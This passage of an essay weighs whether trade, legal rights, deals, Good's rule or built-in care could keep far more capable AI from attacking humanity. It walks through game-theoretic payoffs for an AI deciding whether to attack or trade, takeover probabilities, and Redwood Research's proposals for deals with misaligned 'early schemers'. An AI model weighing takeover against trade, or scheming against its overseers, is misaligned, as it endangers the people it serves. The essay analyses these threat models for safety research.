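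They explain the benefit with a simple game. If humans and AI attack each other, each side gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had. A contract promising not to attack wouldn't help, because the loser wouldn't survive to sue.

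Suppose instead that the two sides can trade, and each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each has gained more than 5,000, so a patient player does better by trading than by attacking. Courts can enforce each exchange because it is small. Peace is stable if both sides expect it, but it still isn't certain, because a player who expects an attack should attack first.

This calculation ignores any preference for getting things sooner. Salib and Goldstein say that including one would generally just mean more exchanges were necessary, but that is true only of very patient players. If an AI discounts the future by a fraction *r* per exchange, an endless series of exchanges is worth

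3 ÷ r

to it. This is more than 5,000 only if *r* is below 0.06%. With one exchange a day, the AI could discount the future by nearly 20% a year and still prefer to trade. With one exchange a year, an AI that discounted by even 0.1% would do better to attack. The payoffs are invented, so these thresholds are only illustrations, but trade has to be large and frequent relative to what the AI could seize.

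Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade promotes peace among humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have traded for centuries have less Hindu-Muslim violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But neither case involved a group that was about to become thousands of times more capable than its trading partners.

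The North American fur trade is a less comforting example. Europeans and then Americans bought furs from Indigenous nations for more than two centuries, which gave traders a reason to keep the peace. The trade did much less to restrain farmers, who wanted the land itself.

Salib and Goldstein accept that AI rights would not protect humanity from an AI that could defeat it with almost no risk or loss. If the first AIs that people considered for rights were already that powerful, they write, "We are dead either way." They would also deny AIs any right to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve themselves, because an AI could use these rights to gain power. This precaution is sensible, but it would put AIs and humans under different laws, and such a clear division makes it easier for one group to rob the other.

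In a 2026 podcast interview with Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill also favoured paying AIs for their work and building institutions through which humans could make credible contracts with them. He would train AIs to be very risk-averse too, so that they would accept a smaller share in return for keeping the peace. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 10% chance of taking over everything and would otherwise end up with nothing. It will want at least 10% of everything to keep the peace if it values resources in proportion to their amount, but only 1% if it values them by their square root, since √0.01 = 0.1. If its chance of success rises to 90%, even the risk-averse AI will want 81%.

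Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) focuses on AIs that are misaligned but too weak to have a good chance of taking over. Such an AI might have no better option than to accept payment for admitting that it was misaligned and helping humans guard against more dangerous successors. AIs strong enough to take over probably wouldn't want this deal, according to a summary of the paper by one of its three authors.

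Even a weak AI would have reason to doubt a human offer. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* notes that AIs are badly placed to judge human promises because humans have so much control over AIs. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* suggests working through human intermediaries who would make promises to the AI. Courts already enforce people's contracts, so the AI would not have to trust a court to side with a machine against a human. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours small, repeated exchanges in which people visibly deliver what they offered. A more basic difficulty is that an AI without coherent goals would be hard to reward, and Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that researchers disagree about whether AIs have such goals.

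These proposals mostly try to make human promises believable to AIs. Humans will eventually need assurance that AIs will keep their own promises once they are stronger, and a court can't provide it if AIs run the court. If an AI promised to leave humanity a tenth of the solar system in two hundred years, for example, nobody could make it keep that promise. So the best deals for humans are those in which the AI delivers first, while humans can still withhold what they promised in return. If an early AI revealed a flaw in its training, humans could use that knowledge to train later models better, and no later AI could undo the disclosure.

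### Good's rule

If an AI followed the statistician I. J. Good's rule and treated its inferiors as it would want its superiors to treat it, humans would not need to enforce anything. But ordinary reciprocity doesn't explain why an AI would follow this rule, because its inferiors couldn't return the favour and its superiors wouldn't have received one. Vinge liked the idea but found its benefit hard to explain.

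One attempt to do so starts from the fact that an AI can't be sure it is the most powerful mind it will ever meet. It might encounter an AI from another civilisation, or its own successors might surpass it. A stronger mind might look at how the AI had treated humans before deciding how to treat it. Even if no stronger mind checks, if such minds reason in much the same way as the AI, its decision to spare the weak is evidence that they will too. Some decision theorists think an agent should count such evidence in favour of a choice, even though the choice doesn't cause the others to act.

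Even a very small chance of benefit would give the AI a reason to spare humans, because doing so might use less than a billionth of its resources. Suppose it saw one chance in a thousand of meeting a superior, and thought that sparing humans would raise its chance of being spared in turn by one in a hundred thousand. The expected gain would be one hundred-millionth of everything it had, which is more than ten times what it gave up.

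However, possibilities this remote can support almost any conclusion. A superior might despise AIs that had wasted resources on humans. It might spare weaker AIs but see no resemblance between them and people. It might not reason like the AI at all. An AI with good evidence that nothing stronger existed would also have no reason to follow the rule.

Human behaviour doesn't help the case. Many people now expect machines to surpass them, so the rule would give them a selfish reason to treat animals better, but few seem to have changed what they eat because of it. If an AI looked to humans for evidence of how the strong treat the weak, that evidence would include factory farms.

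### Pets, pensioners, babies and fungi

Pets depend on a stronger party and mostly do no work, yet many owners spend more on one dog than they will ever give to wildlife. An AI might likewise keep humans out of affection for particular people, a motive that conservation rarely involves. But owners also decide what their dogs eat, whether they breed and often when they die. And people bred dogs to suit themselves, whereas with AI the weaker party, humans, is shaping the stronger one.

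Hanson's retirees are a better match for humans who still own property but have no useful work to do. Workers support pensioners partly because pensioners vote, partly because they are the workers' parents, and partly because the workers expect to grow old themselves. AIs would not expect to grow old as humans do. But an AI that expected newer models to make it obsolete would want a rule that owners keep their property after they stop being useful. It would have a selfish reason to uphold that rule for humans too, unless AIs could agree on a version that covered only obsolete machines.

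Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, suggested in August 2025 that developers should try to give AI something like a mother's instincts. He said that a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Because humans are making the stronger party, they might be able to build in a powerful concern for particular helpless individuals. But mothers evolved this concern because babies carry their genes, and developers would have to find a way to produce it through training. Babies also grow up, while humanity might remain permanently dependent on an AI that overruled people whenever they seemed to be making a mistake.

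Mutualism, in which two species benefit each other, requires neither kindness nor agreement. Grace mentions leafcutter ants, which feed leaves to a fungus in their nests and eat what it grows. If a kind of leaf harms the fungus, the ants stop collecting it. People and AI now have a similar relationship, since AI can't run without the chips and power stations people build, and people increasingly rely on AI. But the fungus no longer produces spores and grows only inside the ants' colonies. People who had forgotten how to run their farms and power grids without AI would depend on it in much the same way, even after it stopped depending on them.
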